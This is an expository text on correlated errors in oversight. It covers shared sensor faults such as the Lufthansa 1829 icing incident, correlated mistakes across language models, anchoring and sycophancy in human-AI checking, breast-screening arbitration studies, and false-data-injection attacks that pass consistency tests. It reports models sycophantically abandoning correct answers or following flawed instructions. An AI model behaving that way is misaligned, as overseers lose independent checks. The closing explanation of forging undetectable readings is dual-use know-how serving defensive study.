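Planted cases can also test adjudicators. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* asked three epidemiologists to re-examine 44 images on which an AI and the original human label disagreed about whether a parasite was present, mixed with 40 images on which the two agreed. Of the 40 agreed images, the panel confirmed all 20 positives but only 15 of the 20 negatives. So when the panel finds a parasite in a disputed image, that may be partly because it finds parasites too readily.

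Those 40 images were also easier than the disputed ones, since the AI and the human had already agreed on them. A better test would use old disputes that a laboratory later settled by another method, such as testing the same blood for the parasite's DNA.

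## Errors that observers and sensors share

If two readers disagree about whether a photograph of a blood smear shows a parasite, a DNA test is a good way to settle the dispute, because blur in the photograph cannot affect the test. A third reader of the same photograph would be less useful, since the blur could mislead all three. That would be a common-cause error, in which one fault or influence makes several channels wrong in the same way. Two errors are independent if knowing about one doesn't help you predict the other.

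### What correlated readings are worth

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two errors move together. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always rise and fall in step. Suppose n readings each have a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With m independent readings, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of readings:

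effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose five observers work out a tank's level from the pressure of the oil. Each adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Uncertainty about the oil's density adds another error of the same size, which is identical for all five. Half of the variance in each reading is therefore shared, so the correlation between any two readings, ρ, is 0.5, and the five readings are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ones. A hundred readings would be equivalent to 1.98, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, which is 2.

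The observers could not discover this by comparing their readings. The five values would scatter by about 1 cm, which suggests that their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45 cm. The true standard deviation is 1.1 cm, because averaging does not reduce the error from the density.

The formula describes typical performance over many readings. It is a poor guide to rare faults, because two sensors may have almost uncorrelated errors for years and then freeze on the same morning.

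### Lufthansa flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 left Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board. Three sensors of the same model measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the flight computers lower the nose when the measured angle passes a limit. The limit falls as the aircraft flies faster.

An interim report by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015) describes how the aircraft climbed through rain into very cold air, where the moving vanes of sensors 1 and 2 froze. Both sensors kept reading about 4.5° for an hour and a half. Sensor 3 still worked, but the computers used only sensors 1 and 2 unless they had rejected one of them.

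Shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet, the limit had fallen to 4.2°, below the frozen readings. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and disengaged the autopilot, which allowed the stall protection to take over. The nose dropped, and the co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain then took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

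About a minute after the nose began to drop, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one that was right. They compare each sensor's reading with the average of all three, and whenever two sensors agree, the third is twice as far from the average as they are. For example, if two sensors read 4.5° and the third reads 1.5°, the average is 3.5°, so the third is 2° away and the others are only 1° away.

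Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* likewise explains that the computer treated two similar values as correct. But rejecting sensor 3 did not start the descent, because the computers had not been using that sensor. The main effect of the rejection was to mislead the people looking for the fault.

The captain had to keep the stick more than halfway back to hold the aircraft level. The crew confirmed the airspeed by checking it against pitch and engine power. They found no procedure for their situation in the handbook. A fault message identified sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested looking at the three angle readings and, if necessary, switching off air data unit 3, which processed that sensor's signal. The crew switched it off, saw no change and switched it on again.

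Sixteen minutes later, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. The crew switched off unit 2 at 8:59, almost an hour after the descent began. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they now had only one source left and changed to a mode without the stall protection. This stopped the automation from acting on the bad sensors, although the crew had not restored the good one. The stick no longer needed a constant pull, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely in Munich.

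Two-out-of-three voting works well against a single faulty sensor, but shared faults can remove most of its benefit. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail on about three flights in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from ice that blocks all three at once, at least two will fail on about one flight in 10,000, more than thirty times as often.

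Looking at each sensor over time would have helped more than comparing the three. A vane that holds exactly the same angle while an aircraft climbs and turns is almost certainly stuck. After several reports of blocked sensors, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required airlines to install software better at detecting them. The FAA estimated the cost at up to $8,225 for each of 1,250 US aircraft. Such a check also works when every sensor is blocked, which no comparison can catch. The US Department of Transportation describes another Airbus on which all the angle sensors became blocked during a climb, leaving no working sensor to compare the others with.

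### Programs and language models that fail together

Separately written programs can share mistakes. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, then ran each version on a million random tests.

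Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight of them failed. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would probably not reduce such failures much.

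In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

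Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The remaining groups averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average single program, so the benefit depended heavily on which three programs were grouped.

Language models show the same tendency when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

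| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of mistaken observers choose one wrong answer, 20% another and 10% a third, two independent observers who are both wrong will agree 54% of the time. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions, but it will mislead an overseer whatever its cause.

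Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but an overseer should not expect those mistakes to be more independent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.79. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%.

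All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 29 of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, almost none would have been. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the 29 may reflect a reading that the models share and most people do not. A tank level has a definite value, and errors in reading it could be more or less correlated than these.

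### When one observer influences the other

A human and an AI have very different weaknesses, which should make their errors less alike. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for this reason that even a mediocre AI can make a laboratory safer. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, and the misses are independent, both will miss only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3).

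Radpour also warns that the errors become correlated when people defer uncritically to the AI. Suppose that for half of the hazards the AI misses, the researcher assumes there is no hazard and does not look. Together they then miss 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 18%, of hazards, only slightly fewer than the 20% the researcher would miss alone. If this happens for more than about 58% of the hazards the AI misses, the researcher would do better without the AI.

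Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is good evidence that the AI helped, but weak evidence that the doctors checked its output independently, because doctors who simply followed a more accurate AI would also make fewer errors.

Even an operator who doesn't defer to the AI can be influenced by it through anchoring, in which a number that someone has already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Suppose an operator would read 0.50 m on a tube gauge, but first sees the AI's reading of 0.56 m. If the operator gives the AI's number a weight of 30%, the reported level becomes 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.518 m. That weight is realistic for some decisions. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) cites studies in which managers gave algorithmic advice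 a weight of 25% to 30%. Reading a gauge may be different, since the operator has something definite to look at.

The gap between the two readings has shrunk from 6 cm to 4.2 cm. If each observer's unaided readings have a standard deviation of 1 cm, the original gap was 4.2 times the standard deviation of the difference between readings, and the new one is just under three times. An alarm set at three standard deviations would have gone off for the original gap but not for the new one.

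Anchoring is hard to discourage because it can make the operator's gauge readings more accurate. If the operator and the AI have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the operator gives 30% weight to the AI's reading, the standard deviation of the operator's error falls to √(0.7² + 0.3²), or 0.76 cm. But that error now has a correlation of 0.39 with the AI's, which makes the operator a worse check on the AI.

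The AI's reading can lose its independence too. In sycophancy, a model tells users what they seem to want to hear, such as by abandoning a correct answer when challenged. Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on business problems, some with flawed instructions from a manager. Some models challenged the flawed assumptions, while others tended to go along with them. The problems called for judgement, so the result does not show how often a model would give up a correct gauge reading.

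An overseer who asks "Are you sure? I see 0.50" may learn little from the reply. Suppose a model withdraws 90% of its wrong readings when challenged, but also 60% of its correct ones. A withdrawal then multiplies the odds that the first reading was wrong by only 1.5 (0.9/0.6). If the odds were even before the challenge, the probability of an error rises from 50% to 60%. The model and the overseer now agree, and a log that keeps only their final readings would not record that they had disagreed.

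The overseer can measure the model's tendency to back down by challenging some readings known to be correct and counting how many it withdraws. In a real disagreement, it is better to get a second opinion by asking again in a new session, without mentioning the other reading or the disagreement.

### Keeping the channels apart

The simplest protection against anchoring and sycophancy is to record both readings before revealing either. Each observer may revise their reading afterwards, but the log should keep the original readings, because only those are independent of the other observer.

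The main drawback is the human time required, because the overseer has to read every case in full rather than only what the AI has flagged. Hiding the AI's answer in only a random tenth of cases takes less time. If the overseer and the AI disagree in 8% of the hidden cases and 3% of the others, showing the answer is suppressing more than half of the disagreements. Someone would still have to check which observer was right in each disagreement.

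Blind readings don't prevent errors that have other shared causes. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still made the same mistakes, because they were solving the same difficult problem. A blurred photograph would likewise mislead a human and an AI even if neither had seen the other's answer.

The best remedy for shared sensor faults is a second instrument that works on a different physical principle. A pressure transmitter and a displacer both depend on the density of the liquid, so both can show the same wrong level even if different companies made them. A dipstick does not depend on density, but someone has to go to the tank to use it.

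Airlines got a more limited remedy after the Lufthansa incident. The FAA (2017) required them to replace the captain's and first officer's angle sensors, if they were of the affected types, with another manufacturer's model, designed to cope better with heavy rain. It allowed one type of older sensor to remain in the third position. An aircraft could therefore carry two makes, which makes it less likely that one design weakness will disable all three sensors, but the two sensors of the same model could still fail together.

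Separate data paths protect only against faults in transmission and display, such as a screen with the wrong scale, and they require extra wiring or a second camera. On the Lufthansa aircraft, each sensor had its own air data unit, but ice had blocked the vanes, so the signals were already wrong when they reached the units. An overseer checking an AI's reading of a photograph should at least look at the original file, since an error in a cropped or enhanced copy could mislead both of them.

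Maintenance can also cause the same fault in separately wired sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008. Water had entered two of its angle sensors when the aircraft was rinsed three days earlier, and the water froze during the flight. Having different people service the sensors on different days would make this kind of shared fault less likely, but would require more visits.

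Using AI models from different families seems to help less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second comes from the correlation. For two equally accurate models, the formula gives:

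| False claims each model accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are averages from Gorbett and colleagues for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity. In the table, changing families lowers the shared error rate by only 1.6 percentage points, while halving each model's error rate lowers it by 5.6. The measured benefit of changing families was even smaller, with pairs from the same family both accepting 9.8% of false claims and pairs from different families 8.9%. With a second type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. An overseer who replaces a good second model with a weaker one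 from another company may therefore end up with more shared errors.

Choosing models by how they behave looks somewhat more promising. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' answers to open-ended questions by compressing them. If two answers compress much better together than separately, they share a lot of structure. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, they picked groups of five models whose answers shared little structure. When they answered by majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The method needs only the models' outputs, but it leaves most of the errors in place.

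An overseer can detect some shared errors by looking for contradictions, without knowing the true value. For example, the overseer can ask two models whether the level is above 0.50 m and, separately, whether it is at or below 0.50 m. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. The check misses errors when the models consistently choose the same wrong side.

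Ordinary testing cannot show that very rare failures are independent, as Butler and Finelli argue for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Planted cases can test a more modest target, but showing with 95% confidence that a human and an AI both misread the same gauge in fewer than one case in 10,000 would take about 30,000 planted cases with no shared mistakes.

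## Who turned out to be right when disagreements were checked

Few overseers can plant 30,000 test cases, but many have records of past disputes that somebody later settled. These records show who was right in practice. They are easy to misread, though, because disputed cases differ from ordinary ones and the answer that settled a dispute may be wrong.

### Disputed cases are not ordinary cases

An office AI agent needs different permissions for different tasks, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) had a language model label the permissions that 600 invented tasks required. A human expert then relabelled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's answers, and the two disagreed on 20. The expert reviewed these 20 with access to the model's reasons and traced 10 to a human mistake and 8 to a model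 mistake, while 2 remained unclear.

The human and the model had each made 688 yes-or-no decisions about these tasks. Excluding the 2 unclear ones, the model was wrong on 8 of 686 decisions (1.2%), but on 8 of the 18 settled disputes (44%). The human was wrong on 1.5% of decisions and 56% of settled disputes. The rates are higher among disputes because these include every case in which only one side made a mistake and none that both got right. The two low rates assume that both were right whenever they agreed, which the expert did not check.

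A formula gives the size of this effect for facts with only two possible values, such as whether a valve is open or closed. Write E₁ for the human's error rate, E₂ for the AI's and B for the share of cases that both get wrong. The two disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

share of disputes in which the AI is right = (E₁ − B) / (E₁ + E₂ − 2B)

Suppose the human misreads 5% of valves and the AI 2%, with independent errors. Both then misread the same 0.1% of valves, which leaves 4.9% that only the human misreads and 1.9% that only the AI misreads. The AI is therefore right in 4.9 / 6.8, or 72%, of disputes, although it is right about 98% of all valves. If the two share more errors and both misread the same 1% of valves, the AI is right in 80% of disputes. However many errors they share, the side with the lower overall error rate is right in more of the disputes.

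In the permission disputes, both sides read the same task description but interpreted its requirements differently. The reference answer was weak because the same person made the human labels and judged them. The sample is also small. With 10 human mistakes in 18 disputes, the long-run share of human mistakes could plausibly be from 31% to 78%.

The same human and model also rated how sensitive each task's data was. In 24 disputes over these ratings, the expert sided with the human 17 times and with the model 6 times, and 1 case was unclear. Who wins one kind of dispute may therefore be a poor guide to who wins another, even when the observers are the same.

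### How breast screening settles disagreements

Breast screening offers much better evidence. Two specialists commonly read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and if they disagree about whether to recall the woman for further tests, other readers decide. Biopsies and later diagnoses then often show whether she had cancer. Several recent studies have made an AI one of the readers.

Most of these disputes seem to be about how to interpret a feature rather than whether it is there. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists examined the 304 places that an AI had wrongly marked as suspicious. Only 23 contained nothing but normal tissue. The other 281 contained something visible, such as a calcium deposit or a dense area, that was not cancer.

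*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of arbitration. It used old mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres to compare the original two human readers with the original first reader paired with an AI from Google. Twenty-two readers, working in twos, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arrangements. One centre's rules required arbitration only for disagreements, while the other's also required it for cases that both readers wanted to recall, so not every arbitrated case was a disagreement. Records from the 39 months after each mammogram showed who had cancer.

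The arbitrators overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it flagged a woman without cancer for recall. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. About 96% of their 2,400 decisions to overrule the AI were therefore correct.

That figure mostly reflects how rare cancer is, so it supports the arbitrators less strongly than it seems to. Comparing how often they dismissed correct flags with how often they dismissed incorrect ones helps show how good their judgment was.

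| Women the AI flagged | Flagged | Arbitrators overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |
| Cancer that the original screening found | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Cancer that appeared only later | about 105 | 80 (about 76%) |

The last row combines 28 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings, with 52 cancers that the next screening found. The arbitrators dismissed flags on these women about as often as they dismissed false alarms. They were very good at recognising cancers that human readers had already found, but showed almost no ability to pick out these 80.

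The AI did not always mark the correct place in these women. The researchers knew the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93. The AI had marked only the correct place in 24 of them, and the correct place along with others in 20. In 4 women with more than one cancer, it had found one and missed another. In the remaining 36, it had marked only the wrong place. An arbitrator who dismissed a mark on healthy tissue was right about that mark, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere or developed it later.

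The arbitrators also had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the arbitrated cases involving the AI. A mark that has not changed in three years looks less alarming, which may explain some of the dismissals. Warren and colleagues also suggest that readers may have been unable to see why the AI recommended a recall.

Before arbitration, at least one member of the human-AI pair had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for the human pair. Arbitration reduced these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%, which removed most of the AI's advantage. The human-AI pair also sent 53% more cases to arbitration.

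### Three trials in working clinics

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Sweden, two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a panel discussed every case that any of them flagged. Real recalls depended on the panel's decisions, whereas Warren's arbitrators knew that theirs would not affect a patient. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports what happened to the cases flagged by each combination of readers.

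| Who flagged the mammogram | Women discussed | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 0.5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 28.3 |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. But among the women it recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist.

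Among all the women the panel discussed, those flagged only by the AI were about twice as likely to have a cancer found as those flagged only by one radiologist. The sixfold difference among recalled women overstates the AI's reliability, because the panel recalled only the few women whose AI flags it found most convincing, which raised the share of cancers among them. Both groups' cancer rates are minimums, because the panel sent 1,800 women with an AI flag and 1,595 with a radiologist's flag home without further tests.

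When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, the panel mostly followed the radiologists. Of the 360 women the panel recalled in these cases, 351 turned out not to have cancer, so the AI had been right about them. When the AI and only one radiologist flagged a mammogram, a quarter of the recalled women had cancer. Agreement between the AI and one radiologist was therefore much better evidence of cancer than agreement between two radiologists, perhaps because the same harmless marks tended to mislead both humans.

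According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers had not yet counted the interval cancers among the women whom the panel did not recall. They acknowledged that distrust may not be the reason for the low recall rate, since the AI may flag signs that radiologists find less obvious.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed a similar procedure with 15,356 women in Germany. Their totals imply that the AI alone flagged 861 women, of whom 10 had cancer. One or both radiologists flagged 1,041 women whom the AI did not, and 13 of them had cancer. The cancer rate was about 1.2% in both groups, compared with 25% among women flagged by both the AI and at least one radiologist.

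All cancers count equally in these totals. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. Four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. An overseer who scores disputes should therefore record who made each mistake and how much harm it would have caused.

In a British screening service, an AI re-examined mammograms and sent 1,345 additional cases back for human review. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), the reviewers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, or 0.8% of the additional cases. They dismissed more than half of the cases after looking at earlier mammograms. In all three trials, about one in a hundred cases that only the AI flagged led to a cancer diagnosis.

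### Removing a mark and adding one

Sossavi and colleagues examined how a person responds to an earlier opinion. Four radiologists gave second readings of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see what the first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, had marked.

Across 1,760 second readings, the radiologists changed the first reader's result from cancer to no cancer 206 times, and were right in 193 of them, or 94%. They changed it from no cancer to cancer 75 times, and were right in only 20, or 27%. Overall, they were right in 76% of disagreements, but that single figure does not show how much their accuracy depended on the direction of the change.

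When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI as if it came from a person. This stricter scrutiny had a downside, because all 13 cancers that the second readers wrongly dismissed were ones the AI had marked. Telling them whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised the rate at which they corrected mistakes from 13.6% to 19.1%. They knew how accurate the AI was in general, but they had no earlier mammograms and saw far more cancers than they would in a clinic, so the exact rates may not carry over to clinical practice.

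### How good the reference answers are

A biopsy is an excellent reference answer, but doctors mostly perform biopsies on women whom the arbitrators decided to recall. Lehnen and colleagues counted a case as negative if the panel dismissed it without further tests, so if the panel wrongly dismissed an AI flag, the study would record a false alarm by the AI and a correct decision by the panel.

Longer follow-up reduces this bias but introduces another problem, because a cancer diagnosed two years later may not have been visible on the original mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the images of 46 interval cancers and judged that 41% had shown no sign of cancer, even though they knew it had later developed. An AI had marked the correct place in 35% of the cases and the wrong place in 24%. Crediting the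 AI whenever a woman it flagged later develops cancer will therefore count some lucky guesses as correct readings.

A randomised trial can compare outcomes without deciding who was right in each dispute. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) describes such a trial in Sweden. AJMC reports that screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial is good evidence that AI can help a screening programme. But the AI supported the radiologists instead of acting as an independent reader, so the result does not show whose reading to follow when the two disagree.

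### Errors that never became disputes

All of these studies cover only cases that somebody flagged. They leave out any AI error that went unnoticed, and two studies with planted errors suggest that overseers often miss such errors.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts scored each video alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed with the AI. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. The experts objected to 44% of the 26 usable planted errors and to 10% of the scores the AI had got about right. They objected to 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off.

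At these rates, an objection multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by 4.4 (0.44 / 0.10). If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, an objection raises the probability of an error to about 59%. If it is wrong only 5% of the time, the probability rises to about 19%, so about four out of five objections would be mistaken. As an AI improves, its overseer will be wrong in a growing share of their disputes, even if the overseer is just as careful as before.

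Scoring a lesson is mostly a matter of interpretation, and the reference answers came from one researcher who had read the AI's comments. The planted errors were probably easier to catch than natural ones, because the researchers kept only those that an expert could verify from the video. One natural error was purely factual: a video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. The AI flagged it, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so a majority vote would have reached the wrong answer by 12 to 1.

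*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote short programs. Some programs contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers knew exactly what was wrong, so the reference answer was excellent. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance would not have been zero. In 36 of the 71 tasks, the participants never produced evidence of this kind, although they fixed two of those defects. In the other 35, they produced it but misread it five times and failed to repair the defect four times.

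In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more to check the program than run the compulsory checks, but often the extra work could not have exposed the defect. After 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to who is right. It is better to ask what the overseer would have seen if the AI had been wrong.

Seeing the underlying facts can help people reject an AI's mistakes. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from a scripted "AI" that was right 60% of the time. They recorded their own decision before seeing the advice. Those who had also seen the satellite positions, the weather and the entry angle followed the AI's wrong advice less often, but still followed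 it roughly 40% of the time.

### How often models misread images

How well the AI sees matters when the dispute is over a raw reading. The AI that Warren and colleagues tested flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers, but marked the cancer itself in only 16%. For cancers that the next screening found, the figures were 29% and 15%. Its marks were therefore in the wrong place in about half of the cases it seemed to get right, although some of these cancers may not have been visible yet. The moving-gauge task described earlier tests perception more directly, and only one of four general-purpose models passed it, in only two settings.

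The AI in Dong and colleagues' study also did worst at judging the visual qualities of videos. It scored them 0.67 points too high on average, compared with 0.24 points for qualities it could judge from the transcript. The average visual bias almost disappeared with a different underlying model, so an overseer should measure this bias again after changing models.

### Who should win by default

One view is that the human should win unless there is evidence against them. People often know things that the AI does not, as the arbitrators did when they had earlier mammograms. They may also find it easy to do a visual task that an AI still sometimes fails. The opposing view is that the more accurate side should win. The formula for disputes supports this for yes-or-no facts if the overseer has to apply one rule to every dispute and all mistakes are equally bad.

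Neither condition holds in breast screening. In 1,902 cases in the German trial, only the AI or only the radiologists raised a flag, and 23 of these women had cancer. If the trial's reference answers are correct, four simple rules would have given the following results.

| Rule | Disputes settled correctly | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologists always win | 864 (45%) | 10 |
| The AI always wins | 1,038 (55%) | 13 |
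| Whoever says "no cancer" wins | 1,879 (99%) | 23 |
| Whoever says "cancer" wins | 23 (1%) | 0 |

The AI was right more often than the radiologists, but following it would have meant missing more cancers. The rule with the best accuracy would have missed all 23 cancers. The panel did better than any of these rules. It looked at each case again and recalled 563 of the women for new tests, which found every cancer the trial counted.

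The evidence therefore favours deciding whom to believe by default according to the kind of dispute. Noyan's expert had good reason to keep the human's ratings of data sensitivity, but almost no reason to prefer the human's permission labels. To set such a default, an overseer needs past disputes of the same kind that were settled by evidence neither side supplied, and should count each direction of disagreement separately. The overseer should also check a random sample of cases where the human and the AI agreed, because a record of disputes leaves out the errors they both made.

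## Forged readings that pass consistency tests

The disputes in breast screening were between observers who made honest mistakes, so records of them are a much weaker guide when someone may be forging the readings. A failing transmitter drifts independently of the other meters, so its error usually violates a balance equation, but a forger can choose false readings that satisfy the equations.

An attacker can sometimes forge consistent readings without knowing the plant's equations. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes how Stuxnet, a computer worm, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Before each attack, the worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor values. It then replayed them in a loop while it ran the centrifuges so fast that they tore themselves apart. The alarm software and the officials in the control room received normal values throughout. Because those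 values were recorded while the plant was working properly, they would have satisfied any balance an engineer checked.

### A change that leaves every residual the same

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, give a general result, which they first published in 2009. Grid operators estimate the state of the grid from meter readings and then look for bad data in the residuals. Write z for the readings, x for the state, e for the random errors and H for the matrix that converts a state into the readings perfect meters would give:

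z = Hx + e

Suppose a forger adds Hδ to the readings, where δ is any change in the state. Least squares then moves the estimated state from x̂ to x̂ + δ, and the residuals become

(z + Hδ) − H(x̂ + δ) = z − Hx̂

The δ terms cancel, so the residuals don't change. The forged readings are exactly what the meters would have shown, with the same random errors, if the grid had been in the other state.

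For a chemical plant, the equivalent condition is that the false change a, added to the readings y, must itself balance, so that Ba = 0. The imbalances are then B(y + a) − c = By − c, the same as before the forgery. The global, nodal and measurement tests depend on the readings only through these imbalances, so their results don't change.

In the four-stream plant, the reconciled flows satisfy the balances, so flows one tenth as large also satisfy them. The table shows the effect of adding one tenth of each reconciled flow to the reading for that stream.

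| Meter | Original reading | Forged reading | Change, in standard deviations | Measurement statistic, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1858 | 0.2026 | 1.0 | −1.08 |
| 2 | 4.7935 | 5.2794 | 9.7 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 1.2295 | 1.3468 | 4.9 | −2.62 |
| 4 | 3.8800 | 4.2654 | 1.9 | −0.13 |

The global statistic stays at 8.455. An engineer would still suspect meters 2 and 3, and would see no sign that the readings now overstate how much material the plant handles by 10%. If a fault had added the same amount to meter 3 alone, the statistic would have risen to about 51.

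Liu and colleagues used a linear approximation, which becomes inaccurate for large grids. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that forged readings that fit the full nonlinear equations can also pass consistency tests, and conclude that grids need additional defences.

### What limits an outsider

An outsider would find such a forgery hard to carry out. The flows in the four-stream plant must keep the proportions 1, 29, 7 and 23, so the forger has to alter all four meters together. If the forger couldn't reach meter 2 and raised only the other three, the global statistic would rise to about 56. On a real grid, many meters are in physically protected substations.

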